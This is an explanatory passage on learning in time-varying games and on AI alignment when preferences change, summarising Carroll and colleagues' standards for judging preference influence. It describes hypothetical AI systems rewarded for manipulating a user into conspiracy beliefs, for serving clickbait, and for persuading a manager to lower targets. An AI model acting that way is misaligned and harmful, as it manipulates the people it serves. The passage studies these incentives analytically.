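When payments change over time, the agents play a time-varying game, in which each round has its own payoffs and equilibria. In *On the Convergence of No-Regret Learning Dynamics in Time-Varying Games*, Anagnostides, Panageas and colleagues (2023) prove results on how closely agents can follow a changing equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Both agents use optimistic gradient descent, a no-regret rule that adjusts each agent's strategy on the assumption that the next payoffs will resemble the last. After each round, each agent sees what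 every action would have earned.

Let gₜ be the most that either agent could have gained in round t by changing its strategy. For some constant C,

Σ gₜ² ≤ C(1 + V_E + V_A),

where V_E is the total distance that the equilibrium moves and V_A is the sum of the squared changes in the payoff table. The average gap over T rounds is therefore at most √(C(1 + V_E + V_A)/T).

For example, suppose C = 1, the equilibrium moves by 0.01 in every round, and the payoffs change by similar amounts. The bound on the average gap then approaches 0.1 and stays there however long the agents play. If the drift is a quarter as fast, the limit is about half as large. The gap is certain to shrink to zero only if the average drift per round also goes to zero.

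An equilibrium can change sharply even when the payoffs barely change. Suppose that one of two actions has a payoff 0.001 higher than the other, and the better action alternates from round to round. An agent that never switches still loses almost nothing. Anagnostides and colleagues therefore measure V_E along a sequence of approximate equilibria and add a penalty for how inexact they are. They construct games in which the exact equilibria move by at least T/2 in total while this measure is arbitrarily close to zero.

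They prove a similar bound for potential games, where agents can use ordinary gradient descent. Here the drift is the sum, over all rounds, of the largest drop in any strategy combination's potential from one round to the next. The bound could apply to drones watching a spreading fire if they know what each of their options would earn. If the fire changes the areas' values slowly, the drones can stay near equilibrium on average without ever settling.

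*Learning in Time-Varying Games* (Duvocelle, Mertikopoulos and colleagues, 2018) shows that agents who see only their own payoffs can stay close to a moving equilibrium if the games are strongly monotone, a condition that gives each game a single equilibrium. *No-Regret Learning in Time-Varying Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) gives an algorithm that adapts to how much the payoffs change and matches the best known guarantees when they turn out to be fixed. *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) extends tracking to agents that have a common cost and play rounds linked by a physical state.

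An average over all rounds can also hide recent failures. *Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (Liu, Yan et al., 2026) gives older gaps exponentially less weight, so agents that track the equilibrium well at first but later lose track of it cannot keep a good score.

In the fishery, however, following the equilibrium closely does not mean the agents are doing well. When the resource is full, universal defection is the equilibrium of the current round, so agents who all defect have a gap of zero even as they destroy the resource they depend on. The bounds measure how well agents respond to current payoffs, but not how those responses affect future payoffs.

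### When the resource is part of the state

The fishery's payoffs can change while its utility function stays fixed. The first table in this section gives the payoffs as a single function of the resource level n and the two agents' actions. If the modeller makes n part of the state, the model becomes a dynamic game with fixed utilities, like the example of the warehouse robots and their batteries. *Nonlinear eco-evolutionary games with global environmental fluctuations and local environmental feedbacks* distinguishes two ways of doing this. In stochastic games, the environment jumps between separate states, while in models like that of Weitz and colleagues, it changes continuously.

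An agent that understands the state can plan for it. A company that owned the whole fishery would hold back now to catch more later. One boat among thousands would gain almost nothing by holding back, because its catch hardly affects the stock. Including the state in the model makes the problem well defined, but small agents still need payments, agreements or the threat of retaliation to solve it.

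### When preferences change

A planner who pays hunters to go after the stag changes what they receive but not what they want. Some systems also change what people want. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models this with an AI system whose action affects both the state s and a person's cognitive state θ, which is everything about the person that affects how they judge an outcome. Each θ has its own reward function R_θ, and different reward functions can assign different rewards to the same action.

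In their main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories, which turns him into a conspiracy theorist, or leave him alone. Bob originally values being left alone at 10 per step and being shown conspiracy theories at −100. Once he is a conspiracy theorist, he values being left alone at −100 and being shown conspiracy theories at 100. The table gives the totals over three steps.

| Preferences used to judge every step | Never show conspiracy theories | Always show them |
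|---|---|---|
| Bob's initial preferences | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's preferences at that step | 30 | 100 |
| Bob's final preferences | 30 | 300 |

The system's best policy depends on which row the designer chooses. Adding up Bob's satisfaction as he experiences it rewards the system for changing him, though it may seem the most natural choice. Over one or two steps, the system leaves him alone because it can't recover the initial loss of 100. Over three or more, changing him gives a higher total. Patience, which supported cooperation in repeated games, therefore gives the system a reason to manipulate Bob here.

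Making the system myopic does not reliably solve this problem. In another example, clickbait attracts a reader now but makes them distrust later recommendations. A system that plans only one step ahead serves the clickbait because it ignores this loss of trust, which a system that plans further ahead can take into account.

Sticking to initial preferences can also go wrong. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. A system that serves this ambition pushes him to become a poet. He comes to hate that life, but the system keeps him in it because his earlier self wanted it.

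The paper compares eight standards, and each has a weakness.

| Standard | Preferences that judge each step | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at that step | Rewards turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist |
| Final | Those the person ends up with | Rewards changing Bob even over a single step |
| Initial | Those the person starts with | Makes Derek an unhappy poet |
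| Natural shifts | Those the person would have had without the system | Also makes Derek a poet |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, with no influence on how they develop | Rules out helpful influence |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Serves clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that the designer considers correct | Someone has to decide which set that is |
| ParetoUD | All sets the person could come to have; none may do worse than if the system did nothing | Often allows only inaction |

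More detailed reward functions may not settle the choice. Carroll and colleagues describe a fitness app that can nudge Diana, who is tired and wants to be left alone. If it does, she becomes energetic and is glad of the nudges. The reward values are the same as in Bob's case, so any rule that uses only those values must treat the two cases alike, yet many people would approve of the app and object to the conspiracy theories.

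### Why adding preferences to the state is not enough

We can make θ part of the state, as we did with the fish, but the designer must first choose a standard for handling changes in preferences. Carroll and colleagues prove that once the designer has chosen one, an ordinary decision problem with a fixed reward function can represent it, if necessary by storing the whole history in the state. For example, a reward function that uses the current θ at each step applies the real-time standard.

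This difficulty did not arise when the warehouse manager might switch the robots from speed to saving energy, because the robots were supposed to follow the current instruction and could not influence it. If they could get the manager to set easier targets, rewarding them for meeting the current target would encourage them to try to persuade the manager.

A defender of the real-time standard could accept the result in Bob's case. If the numbers are right, he gains more than he loses, so changing him is the best policy. Carroll and colleagues reply that this assumes we can add up rewards over time and compare them between a person's earlier and later selves, and philosophers dispute both assumptions. The defender might say instead that if the change were so bad, the original Bob would penalize it much more when more steps lay ahead. But the later Bob could inflate his numbers too, and neither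 would ever have a reason to stop.

Another objection is that people have one true set of preferences, which only seems to change because of moods, mistakes and missing information. Carroll and colleagues doubt this, but argue that it would make little practical difference even if it were true. Existing methods learn preferences from what people say and do, and cannot fully separate lasting values from biases and passing states, so a designer would still see preferences that appear to change and would have to decide which to trust.

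Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, argue that ParetoUD is too cautious. Doing nothing always passes its test, so it may often recommend inaction, as Carroll and colleagues acknowledge. Kanwal and Tran argue that any system people use will shape what they want, and that designers should set limits on how it does so instead of trying to prevent it. They propose that a system should maximise an estimate of a person's well-being over time, subject to constraints. One limits conflict between the person's short-term wants, goals, identity and values. Another, reflective endorsement, limits how much the person would later regret the outcome.

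Reflective endorsement uses the person's final preferences, so it would not protect Bob, who ends up delighted with his conspiracy theories. The other constraints would have to rule out that outcome, for example by limiting manipulation or false beliefs. Kanwal and Tran present their proposal as a sketch and leave open how to measure these things. Each constraint has a tolerance, and whoever sets it decides how much a system may change a person.
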